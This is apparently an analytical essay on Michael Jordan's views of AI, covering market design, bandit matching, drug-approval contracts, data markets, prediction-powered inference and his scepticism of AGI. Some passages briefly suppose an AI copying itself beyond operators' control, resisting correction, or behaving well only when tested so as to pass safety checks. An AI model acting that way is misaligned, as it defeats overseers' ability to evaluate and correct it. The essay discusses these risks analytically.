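| How drivers choose | Cars on the motorway | Motorway time | Average time for all drivers | Hurried drivers who beat the back road |
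|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone to the motorway | 2,000 | 60 min | 60 min | 0 |
| The app adjusts its advice until both roads take equally long | 1,000 | 40 min | 40 min | 0 |
| The app picks 500 drivers by lottery | 500 | 30 min | 37.5 min | about 125 |
| Drivers pay a $5 motorway toll | 500 | 30 min | 37.5 min | 500 |

With 500 cars on the motorway, each driver saves ten minutes, worth $10 to someone in a hurry and $2 to anyone else. A $5 toll therefore attracts exactly the hurried drivers. Their saved time is worth $5,000 in total, compared with about $2,000 for the winners of the lottery. The toll also raises $2,500, enough to pay each driver on the back road about $1.67.

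Most of the improvement in average time comes from an app that accounts for the effect of its own advice, which requires no market. The toll adds information about who is in a hurry. Jordan thought companies were wrong to expect to infer this kind of information from user data. He argued that preferences change from moment to moment, and that collecting enough data to follow them would mean prying into people's private thoughts. An app could ask people whether they are in a hurry, but without a toll, everyone has a reason to say yes.

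But a price measures willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. A poor traveller about to miss a flight may refuse a toll that a rich one pays to get home for lunch. Jordan wrote that drivers could pay "in some currency", which need not be dollars. If every driver received the same weekly allowance of travel credits, the way they spent them would show which trips mattered most to each person. In response to Candès and colleagues, who had discussed fairness as equality of opportunity, Jordan wrote that a system should take account of and respect what everyone values. Equal credits would do this better than a toll in dollars.

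Conversable Economist could think of "all sorts of issues and concerns" about the argument but still found it plausible. Jordan said that markets need regulation and compared them to gravity, which civil engineers have to respect even though it sometimes brings down bridges.

### What the market analogy can support

Markets use prices to coordinate other people's goals, such as a farmer's wish for an income and a cook's wish for tomatoes, without an overall plan for feeding a city. But they still have an aim in the sense that the argument for extinction risk requires, since they tend to move goods to whoever will pay most for them. This can differ badly from what people need. During a famine, merchants may ship grain out of a hungry district because the people there have no money.

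Markets can also be hard to shut down. The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but smugglers and illegal bars kept the trade going because each could still profit. So something like the second and third steps of the argument, misdirected aims and resistance to correction, can occur in a system without a central mind.

A market is less threatening than the machine in the argument mainly because its members are people who have to live with the results, want different things, and can vote to change the rules. They may lobby against a regulator, but the market as a whole does not devise a strategy to defeat one. This protection weakens if software takes over their decisions. Jordan suggested that many market decisions require little of a human being, and that engineers could copy them while concentrating on the system as a whole. The outcome would then depend partly on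 the software's goals, and its developers would face the alignment problem again for each kind of participant.

Lo's work suggests another limit. According to Finadium's *Bloomberg*, a summary of one of his talks, his "adaptive markets hypothesis" is that efficient-market theory is incomplete rather than wrong. If participants panic together, prices can spread their mistake instead of correcting it.

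The existence of a second kind of intelligence also doesn't show how soon someone could build the first. People flew in balloons for over a century before the aeroplane, but no one could have predicted from the balloons when it would arrive. Jordan's separate reason for thinking that human-imitative AI was distant was that scientists were very far from a mathematical understanding of thought. This is persuasive only if people have to understand thought before they can build a machine that does the same work.

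In the reply, Jordan called the effort to build such a machine grand and worthy, and allowed that science fiction could help people reflect on the long-term consequences of technology. He wanted people to return to the problems of the current century, but he did not argue that such a machine would be harmless.

### Hanson's defence of deep learning

Hanson, the Rutgers psychologist, answered the Medium version of the essay with a rebuttal titled "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing". In a later interview with Hinton for AIhub, he recalled that the rebuttal had attracted some attention, "mainly from Mike". Hanson and Jordan debated the question in a conversation they recorded in June 2021.

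Hanson described meeting Google researchers at a large ML conference, probably in 2017, whose program translated between languages astonishingly well. When he asked how they handled syntax, they said they didn't know much about it and were not really working with a linguist. Hanson found this frightening. Jordan said he didn't think the program would be very successful in the real world, and Hanson replied that people were already using it. Hanson had the stronger argument here, since Jordan's own essay had named translation as a service that extended people's ability to communicate.

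Hanson's second argument was that deep networks acquire abilities nobody can predict from a description of their parts. He told a story about the researcher Gerald Tesauro, who had trained a backgammon network on examples he had labelled himself. Hanson asked him what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro went back to IBM and had two networks play each other for about a month. He then reported that the program was beating him and he didn't know how. In Donoho's terms, the new version went beyond Tesauro's skill instead of recycling it.

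But Hanson also complained that the networks had far too many adjustable weights and that nobody knew why they worked, and he thought another backlash was possible. He was sure that no network with trillions of weights would suddenly become intelligent. None did so overnight, but the larger networks of the next few years could write, translate and program, and no backlash stopped developers from building bigger ones.

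Jordan was less troubled by the mystery. He pointed out that even a nearest-neighbour program, which treats each new case like the most similar one in its memory, would find patterns nobody understood if given enough data. He cared more about what happens when people put such systems into society, where users have their own interests. That is a reasonable research topic, but Hanson's observation matters more to the dispute over AGI. If developers can produce abilities they neither designed nor understand, their lack of understanding is weak evidence that further abilities are far away, and it makes dangerous ones harder to anticipate.

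They disagreed about DeepMind too. Jordan called its game-playing systems a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. He was much more impressed by its work on protein folding, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, and expected it to be a lasting contribution to knowledge, although it had not solved the whole problem. In 2024 two of the company's researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. When Hanson asked whether it still annoyed him to hear it called AI, Jordan said that it was "optimization and biological knowledge brought together in a good engineering way". This may be accurate, but it makes his scepticism hard to test, because no success will ever count as progress towards AI if it stops being AI once someone can explain it as engineering.

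### Autonomy

Jordan told Hanson that he could live with arguments about the word "intelligence", but that he disliked "autonomy". He compared the wish for machines that do everything by themselves to a child riding a bicycle and shouting "look, Ma, no hands". He said that a sky full of planes that each decided where to fly would probably be chaos, and that people needed systems that communicate and cooperate.

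Hanson suggested that self-driving cars could form a market and negotiate with each other for space. Jordan liked the economics but did not believe it could solve everything. When Hanson objected that an unregulated market can make one person a billionaire and leave another homeless, Jordan replied that there are many kinds of market, and that a system matching kidney donors with patients can and should have rules about who gets what.

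He also thought that markets could restrain bad actors by giving them reasons to behave or by driving them out. But he said that a car has a "limited radius of danger", whereas social media can copy as many bits as anyone wants. This distinction limits his argument about markets, because AI systems are also software, and a harmful one, like social media, can run in thousands of places before buyers or regulators respond.

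Hanson then raised "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton and others proposed that maximising reward could produce general intelligence. Hanson imagined robots built on this principle caring for the elderly in 20 or 30 years. Jordan preferred to start from what people need, and said he was uncomfortable with autonomous robots that "might go 'haywire' and do who knows what". In slides for a signal-processing conference, Jordan (2023) wrote that autonomy should be a secondary goal at best, "given the many attendant dangers".

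This brings Jordan closer to the people who worry about extinction than his usual tone suggests. He and they both regard a capable machine acting on its own as dangerous. But Jordan treats autonomy as a design choice that engineers can reject, while many of his opponents think someone will build autonomous machines anyway.

They may also differ over how much people can learn from failure. Jordan told Hanson that the first chemical engineers built things before the science was finished, sometimes failed, and learned by doing. That works when people can still find the cause of a failure and change the design, as they usually can even after a deadly explosion at a chemical plant. It would not work for a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

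Unless the rules make companies pay for the risks they create, competition rewards the autonomy that Jordan wanted to avoid, because a company that can leave an AI agent unsupervised saves the cost of a supervisor.

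## Designing markets and measuring uncertainty since 2019

Since 2019, one of Jordan's main research subjects has been mechanism design, which means choosing rules that change what self-interested people and companies find worthwhile, so that their choices produce a desired outcome. His Martian restaurants and airport roads illustrated this informally. In papers with students and colleagues, he has also specified what each participant knows, wants and can do, and proved what follows. Four of these papers deal with job matching, drug trials, the sale of personal data and the correction of AI predictions. Jordan used all but the job-matching paper as examples in his 2025 position paper.

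### Learning while competing for workers

On online labour markets such as Upwork, an employer with a stream of similar tasks learns how good a worker is by hiring them. In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) asked what happens when many employers learn this way at once and compete for the same workers.

Part of their model comes from the theory of stable matching, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962. A matching is stable if no employer and worker would both rather have each other than their current partners. Gale and Shapley's procedure always finds one. Every employer makes an offer to its favourite worker, each worker keeps the best offer and rejects the rest, and rejected employers try their next choice until the rejections stop. The result gives every employer the best partner it could have in any stable matching, and every worker the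 worst.

The other part is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler has to use some plays for exploration, which means trying machines to learn about them, and can use the rest on the machine that looks best so far. Regret is the total payout the gambler loses by not playing the best machine from the start. If that machine pays 0.8 on average and the gambler uses 100 plays on one that pays 0.6, those plays add 20 to the regret.

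In the combined model, the employers are the gamblers and the workers are the machines. If several employers choose the same worker, the worker takes the employer it likes best and the others get nothing in that round. Liu and colleagues compare an employer's results with what it would get from its partner in a stable matching, rather than from its favourite worker every time, since that worker may prefer another employer. When there are several stable matchings, they use both the employer's best and its worst stable partner as benchmarks.

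One solution is for the platform to send every employer to every worker in turn, and then run Gale and Shapley's procedure once on the resulting estimates. With enough exploration, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a million rounds cost roughly twice as much as a thousand. But the platform has to know in advance how similar the workers are. If Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that matters, *N* the number of employers and *n* the number of rounds, each employer should try each worker

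*h* = (4/Δ²) · log(1 + *n*Δ²*N*/4)

times. With two employers, a million rounds, Δ = 0.1 and results that typically vary by about 1, that is about 3,400 trials. If Δ is 0.05, it is about 11,400.

Another method doesn't require this knowledge. In round *t*, an employer that has hired a worker *T* times gives that worker the score

average reward so far + √(3 log *t* / 2*T*).

The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the employer gains experience with the worker. The employers rank the workers by score, and the platform computes a new matching every round. For a lone gambler, this method corrects its own mistakes, because a machine with an undeserved high score gets more plays and its score comes down. Liu and colleagues found that competition can prevent the correction. Their example has three employers and three workers:

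| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | worker 1 | worker 2 | worker 3 |
| Employer B | worker 2 | worker 1 | worker 3 |
| Employer C | worker 3 | worker 1 | worker 2 |
| Worker 1 | B | C | A |
| Worker 2 | A | B | C |
| Worker 3 | C | A | B |

If the employers know their own preferences, each gets its first choice. But if C has had bad luck with worker 3 and ranks worker 1 first, its offer displaces A from worker 1. A then turns to worker 2 and displaces B, and B turns to worker 1 and displaces C. C ends up with worker 3, its true first choice, while A and B are left with their second choices. Because C never gets to hire worker 1, it never gathers the evidence that would correct its ranking, and A and B can be left with their second choices in every round.

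The new matching is also stable and gives every worker their first choice, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whose interests matter. Liu and colleagues prove only that, with this method, an employer's regret relative to its worst stable partner grows logarithmically.

Employers might also lie about their rankings. If all the others rank workers by score, the most a single employer can gain by lying, compared with always getting its best stable partner, grows only logarithmically. Lying therefore gains it little when there is only one stable matching. Liu and colleagues left open how much it could gain when there are several, and their result doesn't cover employers who lie together.

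The model also assumes that workers' preferences are fixed and known to the platform, and that employers' average rewards never change. Researchers have since studied markets that change over time and markets in which one participant can have several partners. Recent papers in this area include *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025) and *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026).

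### Contracts that make bluffing unprofitable

The employers in that model have to learn the facts. In many markets, one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, which economists call information asymmetry. The informed party may have good reason to keep quiet. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues studied a drug company (the "agent") that knows whether its drug works and a regulator (the "principal") that doesn't.

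In their example, a clinical trial costs $10 million. An effective drug passes 80 percent of the time and a useless one 5 percent of the time. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect 0.05 × $100 million − $10 million, a loss of $5 million, so it won't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the company can expect to gain $40 million, so it has a reason to run the trial even though the test is just as accurate. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and all the companies run trials, 56 percent of the approved drugs will be useless. A stricter test that passes only 0.5 percent of useless drugs would restore the expected loss of $5 million.

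In general, a company can expect to profit from testing a useless drug when the drug's chance of approval is greater than the cost of the trial divided by the payoff from approval. The conventional 5 percent threshold doesn't take either amount into account. Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang write in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that ordinary testing does nothing to discourage a company that knows its drug is a placebo.

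Bates and colleagues' remedy relies on e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis (here, that the drug doesn't work) is true. For example, suppose the e-value is 20 if the drug passes the trial and 0 if it fails. The expected e-value is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 for a useless drug and 0.8 × 20 = 16 for an effective one. An e-value is like the payout on a $1 bet that the drug works, at odds that give the gambler no profit on average if it doesn't.

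The regulator uses e-values to limit how much the company may earn:

1. The company chooses a rule *f* from a menu. The rule sets a profit cap for every possible trial result.
2. The company pays *C* for the trial.
3. The trial produces a result *Z*.
4. The company may sell the drug until it has earned *f*(*Z*).

Bates and colleagues prove that companies with useless drugs have no expected profit exactly when every rule on the menu is *C* times an e-value. If *f*(*Z*) = *C* · *E*, the company's expected profit is at most *C* times (the expected value of *E*, minus 1). For a useless drug, this is zero or less exactly when *E* is an e-value. In the example, the cap is $10 million × 20 = $200 million if the drug passes and nothing if it fails. A company with a useless drug can expect to break even at best, while one with an effective drug can expect a profit of up to $150 million.

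This theorem nearly restates the definition, but the paper's more useful results build on it. The regulator may not know how many useless drugs companies could submit. If any rule on the menu lets bluffers profit, nearly all the applicants could be bluffers, and the public would be worse off than with no drugs at all. If no rule does, bluffers stay away, and the worst outcome for the public is no benefit. Only menus made from e-values therefore give the regulator the best possible worst case.

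The regulator can also offer every such rule and let the company choose. A company that expects to earn at most *R* does best with the most powerful test whose false-approval rate is *C*/*R*. With a $1 billion market and a $10 million trial, that rate is 1 percent. The regulator doesn't have to know the size of the market, because the company has a reason to choose the right threshold. The cap also doesn't have to hurt companies with good drugs, because the e-value of an effective drug typically grows exponentially with the number of patients. A somewhat larger trial can therefore raise the cap above anything the company could earn.

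Bates and colleagues then examined three simplified versions of the approval process at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assumed total trial costs of $50 million and calculated how much a company could expect to make from a placebo:

| What the company must show | Chance of approving a placebo | If approval is worth $1 billion | If it is worth $10 billion | If it is worth $100 billion |
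|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| A stronger result in one trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The standard in the last row is looser than the FDA's usual one, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. Andrew Lo, who had disagreed with Jordan in 2019, co-wrote an analysis that recommended thresholds from 1 to 30 percent, depending on the type of drug. Bates and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how companies would respond. Their own figures assume cheap trials, and the danger is greatest for unusually profitable drugs. The economist Aleksey Tetenov had calculated that even a 15 percent error rate would deter bluffing for an average drug.

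The table also leaves out lawsuits, insurers who refuse to pay and damage to a company's reputation, all of which discourage bluffing. More fundamentally, companies seldom know whether their drugs work. The contract deters a company that knows it is bluffing, but one that mistakenly gives a useless drug an even chance of working will still run the trial. Under the $200 million cap, it expects to make 0.5 × $160 million + 0.5 × $10 million − $10 million = $75 million.

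Later papers deal with this uncertainty. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), each contract on the menu sets a cost, a reward and a threshold for approval, and the company's choice reveals how confident it is. Suppose one contract costs $10 million and pays $30 million after a successful trial, another costs $20 million and pays $50 million, and both use the test from the example. A company that thinks its drug has a 20 percent chance of working should decline both. At 50 percent it should take the cheaper contract, and at 90 percent the more expensive one. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), a regulator can use such menus to make decisions as good as if it knew the company's private estimate. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) covers experiments run in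 stages and describes a related model in which the regulator pays part of the cost.

### The sale of personal data

Mastercard sells information about its cardholders' transactions to other businesses. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, use it as an example of a platform that serves a user and sells data about that user to a buyer, such as an advertiser. The user values the service but loses privacy when the buyer learns about them. The platform can add random noise to the data, which protects the user but lowers the price of the data.

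The participants move in order:

1. Each platform decides whether to operate and how much noise to add.
2. The user decides which platforms to join.
3. The platforms set their prices.
4. The buyer decides which data to buy.

Fallah and colleagues measure information by how much it reduces the error in an estimate of the user's characteristics. In the model's units, each platform that the user joins brings the user a benefit of ½. If the buyer learns an amount *I*, the user's net benefit is

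½ × (number of platforms joined) − α*I*,

where α is how much the user minds. The buyer gains β*I* minus the price. A platform earns ½ from providing the service plus whatever it gets for the data, and pays a cost *c*. If *c* is below ½, it can survive without selling data. Fallah and colleagues have large firms in mind here, and they think of small firms as the ones with higher costs.

Suppose α = 5, β = 1 and there is one platform. The user will join if 5*I* is no more than ½, so the platform adds just enough noise to bring *I* down to 0.1, which leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. The platform would lose the user if it added less noise, and any more would lower the price it gets.

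A second platform doesn't help the user. If the user gained anything overall, one of the platforms could reduce its noise slightly, charge more for the data and still keep the user. With two platforms whose data are equally relevant to the buyer, *I* rises to 0.2, and the user gains 1 from the services and loses 1 in privacy. The buyer benefits from competition because the two sets of data overlap, so each is worth only what it adds to the other. The buyer pays about 0.18 for information worth 0.2.

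Zero here means that the user is no better or worse off than without any platforms, and so gets no share of the value the market creates. This weakens Jordan's suggestion in the position paper that platforms have a reason to offer meaningful privacy because users will shop around. In the 2024 model, platforms offer some privacy, but only enough to keep the user from leaving.

Fallah and colleagues then considered what a regulator could do. The following illustration keeps α = 5 and β = 1, and has a large platform with a cost of 0.3 and a small one with a cost of 0.52. In each case, the minimum noise is the highest level at which the small platform can still cover its cost.

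| Rule | Platforms that operate | Benefit from services | Privacy loss | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban on selling data | large only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same minimum noise for both | both | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ban for the large platform, minimum noise for the small one | both | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A complete ban is best for users only if every platform can survive without selling data, or if the data are worth too little to keep the small platforms in business. Otherwise, users lose the services of the small platforms. There is some evidence of this in practice. Fallah and colleagues cite research that found the number of new apps fell by half after the European Union introduced its data protection law, the GDPR.

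The rule in the last row requires a regulator who can tell which platforms need the income, and a large platform would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its costs. The model also has only one user. With many users, data about similar people can reveal a lot about someone who shares nothing, so leaving a platform may not protect that person. Fallah and colleagues list this as future work.

### Correcting a model's predictions

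Participants in such markets often rely on predictions from a model that someone else built. In 2023 Jordan, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Clara Fannjiang and Tijana Zrnic introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), a way to use a model's predictions without assuming they are accurate.

Suppose that a health service wants to know what share of patients have a disease. A program has examined the scans of 10,000 patients and found the disease in 70 percent of them. Doctors have also established the truth for 100 other patients from the same population. For those 100, the program's share is 0.10 too high. PPI subtracts this average error from the average prediction:

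estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*′ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*X*ⱼ) − *Y*ⱼ) = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

Here *f* is the program's prediction, *X*′ᵢ are the *N* = 10,000 unlabelled cases, *X*ⱼ are the *n* = 100 labelled ones and *Y*ⱼ are the true answers. The 95 percent interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the predictions/*N* + variance of the errors/*n*).

If the program raised 12 false alarms and missed two cases among the 100 patients, the variances are 0.21 and 0.13. The three possible methods then compare like this:

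| Method | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.70 | 0.691 to 0.709 |
| The 100 labelled cases only | 0.60 | 0.504 to 0.696 |
| PPI | 0.60 | 0.529 to 0.671 |

The naive interval is the narrowest, but it is also the worst because it does not account for the program's bias. With a million predictions, it would shrink to about 0.699 to 0.701 and still be wrong. PPI's interval is about a quarter narrower than the one from the labelled cases alone. To get the same precision without the program, doctors would have to examine about 180 patients instead of 100.

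Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program. They asked whether phosphorylation, a chemical change that cells use to control proteins, is associated with the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no association. According to Jordan, intervals based on AlphaFold's predictions alone could be too narrow and miss the true value, even though the program is very accurate overall. He describes the proteins as exhibiting quantum fluctuations, but the test concerned parts with no fixed shape. Scientists often ask about proteins for which there are few past measurements, and high average accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on those proteins.

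PPI doesn't always improve on using the labelled data alone. If the program had raised 30 false alarms and missed 20 cases, its average error would still be 0.10, but PPI's interval would extend about 0.14 either side of the estimate, wider than the interval from the labelled cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions according to how informative they are. In a test on deforestation in the Amazon, the original method did worse than using the labelled data alone when there were few unlabelled cases, and the weighted version did better than both.

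The improvement can make intervals less reliable when labels are scarce. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested a version that uses the same few labels to set the weight and to compute the estimate. On data from AlphaFold and on photographs of galaxies, its intervals missed the true value more often than intervals computed from the labelled data alone. Using separate parts of the data for the two tasks largely fixed this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that if a program's predictions are informative for some kinds of case and misleading for others, using only the informative ones can be better than using them all.

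PPI puts error bars on an average, whereas in 2014 Jordan wanted them on every prediction. The labelled cases also have to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If the doctors in the example had used an older scanner for their 100 patients, the correction could be wrong in the same way as the geneticist's 1 in 20.

Jordan thinks PPI could also discourage dishonesty, because a company that supplies a model has less reason to bias it if its customers will check the predictions against their own data. This is plausible when customers have such data and can switch suppliers, but the AlphaFold test didn't examine how companies behave.

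### United Masters

Jordan's main example of a working market is United Masters, a company that distributes recordings for independent musicians. He sits on its board and advised on the design of its market. Jordan describes it as a three-way market between musicians, listeners and brands. ML systems recommend songs to listeners and help brands find music that suits their customers. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid immediately. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the musician too. Ordinary streaming services make their money from subscriptions and advertising, and Jordan thinks they have little incentive to pass it on to musicians.

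Jordan writes that UnitedMasters has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, that its customers include the National Basketball Association, Bose and State Farm, and that it has created jobs. The Information reported a $50 million investment in 2021 that valued the company at $550 million. Music Business Worldwide's *UnitedMasters strengthens executive team with four appointments* (2026) mentions several recent successes, including an album by Brent Faiyaz that entered a Billboard R&B chart at number one.

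According to The Root, the company at first charged nothing upfront and kept 10 percent of a musician's revenue. The company's *Elevate Your Game* describes a later plan that costs $19.99 a year and lets musicians keep all their royalties. This plan is cheaper than the original terms for anyone who earns more than about $200 a year.

These facts show that many musicians want the service and that some do very well, but not how much difference the three-way market makes. Measuring that would require knowing what a typical member earns, how much of it comes from brands, and what similar musicians earn elsewhere. Joining costs so little that the 1.5 million could include many people who earn almost nothing. A star might have succeeded with any distributor. The design may favour musicians who are already popular, since brands can see which songs have done well and will probably ask for more of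 the same.

### When participants can ignore the rules

Jordan's market models assume that somebody can enforce the rules. The labour platform decides who works for whom, the data platform adds the noise it promised, and no company can sell a drug without a licence. If the company with the useless drug could instead spend $10 million on selling it illegally, with a 2 percent chance of earning $1 billion, its expected gain would be $10 million, whatever menu of licences was on offer.

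A theorem about a participant's best move covers only the moves that the model allows. According to the third step of the argument about extinction, a machine may have reason to look for other moves, such as copying itself to computers that its operators don't control. Payments also might not influence it if the outcome it works towards doesn't depend on money.

Contracts can still bind the companies that build AI systems, and one lesson regulators can take from Jordan's work is that tests should become stricter as approval becomes more valuable. If testing a system costs a company $50 million and approval is worth $100 billion, the test must pass fewer than 1 in 2,000 unsafe systems to deter a company that knows its system is unsafe. But a company may not know, and the contract doesn't deter honest mistakes. A threshold based only on costs and profits also doesn't account for how much harm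 a mistake would do or whether anyone could undo it.

Such a standard might not be difficult to meet. Suppose the regulator calls a system unsafe if it does something catastrophic in at least 1 in 10,000 uses. About 76,000 independent tests without a failure would be enough, because an unsafe system would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing them all. Software can run that many tests quickly. But the calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bates and colleagues likewise assume that nobody can secretly influence the outcome of the trial, and PPI relies on the program making the same kinds of error on labelled and unlabelled cases. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a system that behaved well only then could pass all 76,000 tests.

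## Language models as collectives, 2020 to 2025

While Jordan worked on markets, LLMs grew from a research topic into products with hundreds of millions of users. His opinion of AGI hardly changed, but his main argument did. In 2020 he said that computers were nowhere near understanding language. By 2025 he granted that LLMs worked better than one would have expected, and argued that people were wrong to see each of them as a single mind.

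### Before ChatGPT

Jordan appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2020, a few months before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. When Fridman asked about the deeper dreams of AI, Jordan said they were "500 years from now". He compared people who discussed them to ancient Greeks saying it would be neat to get to the moon.

His reason was that people know very little about the brain. Under an electron microscope, he said, a single synapse (the junction between two neurons) looks like a city of its own. He compared trying to understand thought from the brain's electrical signals to watching a city's emissions from a satellite and drawing conclusions about its economy without any economic concepts. But Jordan had argued in 2014 that deep learning did not succeed because of knowledge of the brain. If so, ignorance of the brain is a weak reason to expect progress to take centuries.

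He also told Fridman that a program could fake a conversation by reworking sentences people had already used, but that deep understanding of language was "not going to happen". Google had demonstrated a program that telephoned restaurants and passed for a human caller, which he thought was partly a publicity stunt. Google's search engine, Amazon and Uber impressed him more because they brought value to many people. His distinction between faking and understanding is hard to test, since he didn't name anything that a program with deep understanding could do but a good imitator couldn't.

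A year later Jordan complained that people talked as if intelligent thought inside computers were responsible for recent progress. Pretz (2021), in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, profiled him for the engineering association IEEE. Jordan told her that discussions of superintelligence were fun but a distraction from building very large systems that work, help people and "do not amplify inequities". The Institute (2021) reprinted the profile that September. It also repeated his statements from a 2018 essay that computers would not match human abstract reasoning about real situations "for the foreseeable future", and that the systems behind "AI technology" did not form and pursue long-term goals. If systems continued to lack such goals, the argument for extinction risk would fail at its third step, because a system with no lasting aim has no reason to resist correction.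 But Jordan was describing the systems of 2018, not what developers could build later.

### "How AI Fails Us"

In December 2021 Jordan and six co-authors published *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021), a broader attack on the leading AI companies. The paper criticised what it called "actually existing AI", meaning the attempt to build autonomous machines that exceed people's general abilities. It identified this aim in the mission statements of OpenAI and DeepMind and in LeCun's goal of human-level AI. It argued that the aim leads companies to compete with workers, to treat independence from people as a mark of intelligence, and to concentrate money and decisions in a small group of engineers.

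Their economic argument, which came largely from the work of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, was that matching human performance is often the least useful target. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour. A machine that does the same work for $19 replaces the clerk and saves only $1. One that does it for $2 also replaces the clerk but saves $18, which can lower prices or pay for other work. A machine that is much worse than the clerk replaces nobody. Siddarth and colleagues therefore preferred technologies that create new tasks and tools for tasks that people do badly, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Acemoglu still held this view in June 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that automation raises productivity only if machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that AI would do more good by letting workers do things they could not do before.

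The paper cites an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality since the mid-1970s. It acknowledges that this automation did not use what people now call AI. The estimate is evidence about machines that replace workers, and LLMs may or may not follow the same pattern.

The authors' view of autonomy was surprisingly close to that of the people who fear extinction. They relied on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a bad guide once someone optimises it. For example, a social network that maximises clicks may promote outrage because angry people click. They agreed that such failures are most serious when a system pursues an ambitious goal on its own with few limits, and cited Bostrom's paper-clip machine as the standard illustration. They found it strange that the same community called for powerful autonomous machines and also named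 them as the greatest long-term danger. They proposed building limited systems that depend on people at every stage.

This would remove much of the danger if everyone did it. But the paper offers no way to stop a company that prefers autonomous AI, apart from persuading researchers and funders to support something else. It expresses little faith in work on ethics, safety or redistribution that leaves the main aim in place, and compares such work to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France.

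Their alternative was "digital plurality", a mixture of many technologies that help people cooperate. They pointed to Wikipedia and to Taiwan, where they said more than half of the 24 million people had used online platforms to discuss public policy. They admitted that they had no measure of the overall value of such projects. They wrote that they disagreed about many things, so the paper may not reflect Jordan's opinion on every point. Its criticism of autonomy does match what he told Hanson.

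Earlier in 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander had replied sharply to an article by Acemoglu in the *Washington Post*. His main charge, in a reading of the reply on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), was that Acemoglu had argued "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later". Alexander objected that the harm AI already does is no evidence against greater harm in the future. The joint paper mostly escapes this criticism, because it predicted that present harms would get worse if companies carried on. The criticism applies better to Jordan's remark to Pretz that superintelligence was a distraction from the real problem, since both problems could be real.

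### From ChatGPT to the Paris summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed six months later. According to *Expert*, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN's summary of its July 2023 interview with Jordan, he called LLMs a "powerful tool" with big limitations and said that smart machines killing all humans was science fiction. He wanted systems that could deal with uncertainty and "what if" questions. The limitations he described were good reasons not to fear the models of 2023, but the statement's signatories were mostly worried about later models.

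He was blunter in February 2025, when he opened a scientific conference held just before an international AI summit in Paris. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* reported that Jordan described such claims as "hype and hysteria". According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he said in the speech that Altman and Elon Musk wanted to take all of humanity's knowledge for free, spend billions or trillions of dollars turning it into a super-AGI, and save the world with it. He called the idea "nonsense" and a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream", and thought it would first make money for the companies marketing it.

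Most researchers in the survey that Brookings cited shared Jordan's doubts about the technology. Digital Journal reported that some academics saw the companies' claims as a way to attract attention. LeCun told the Paris conference that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, because a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest LLMs are trained on.

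According to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, which hosted the conference, LeCun called for AI that could learn and reason autonomously, while Jordan argued for many agents interacting as they do in an economy. Both objected to how AI was being pursued, but Jordan also objected to the goal.

Jordan also said that regulators should deal with the "equilibria" of social and technical systems instead of the underlying algorithms. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. For example, inspecting a route-finding app's code would not reveal the traffic jam the app causes when too many drivers follow its directions. His advice suits traffic, where a regulator can watch the jam form and change the rules. It is less suitable for irreversible harm, because the regulator would have to act before the system reached an equilibrium.

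### The language model as a culture

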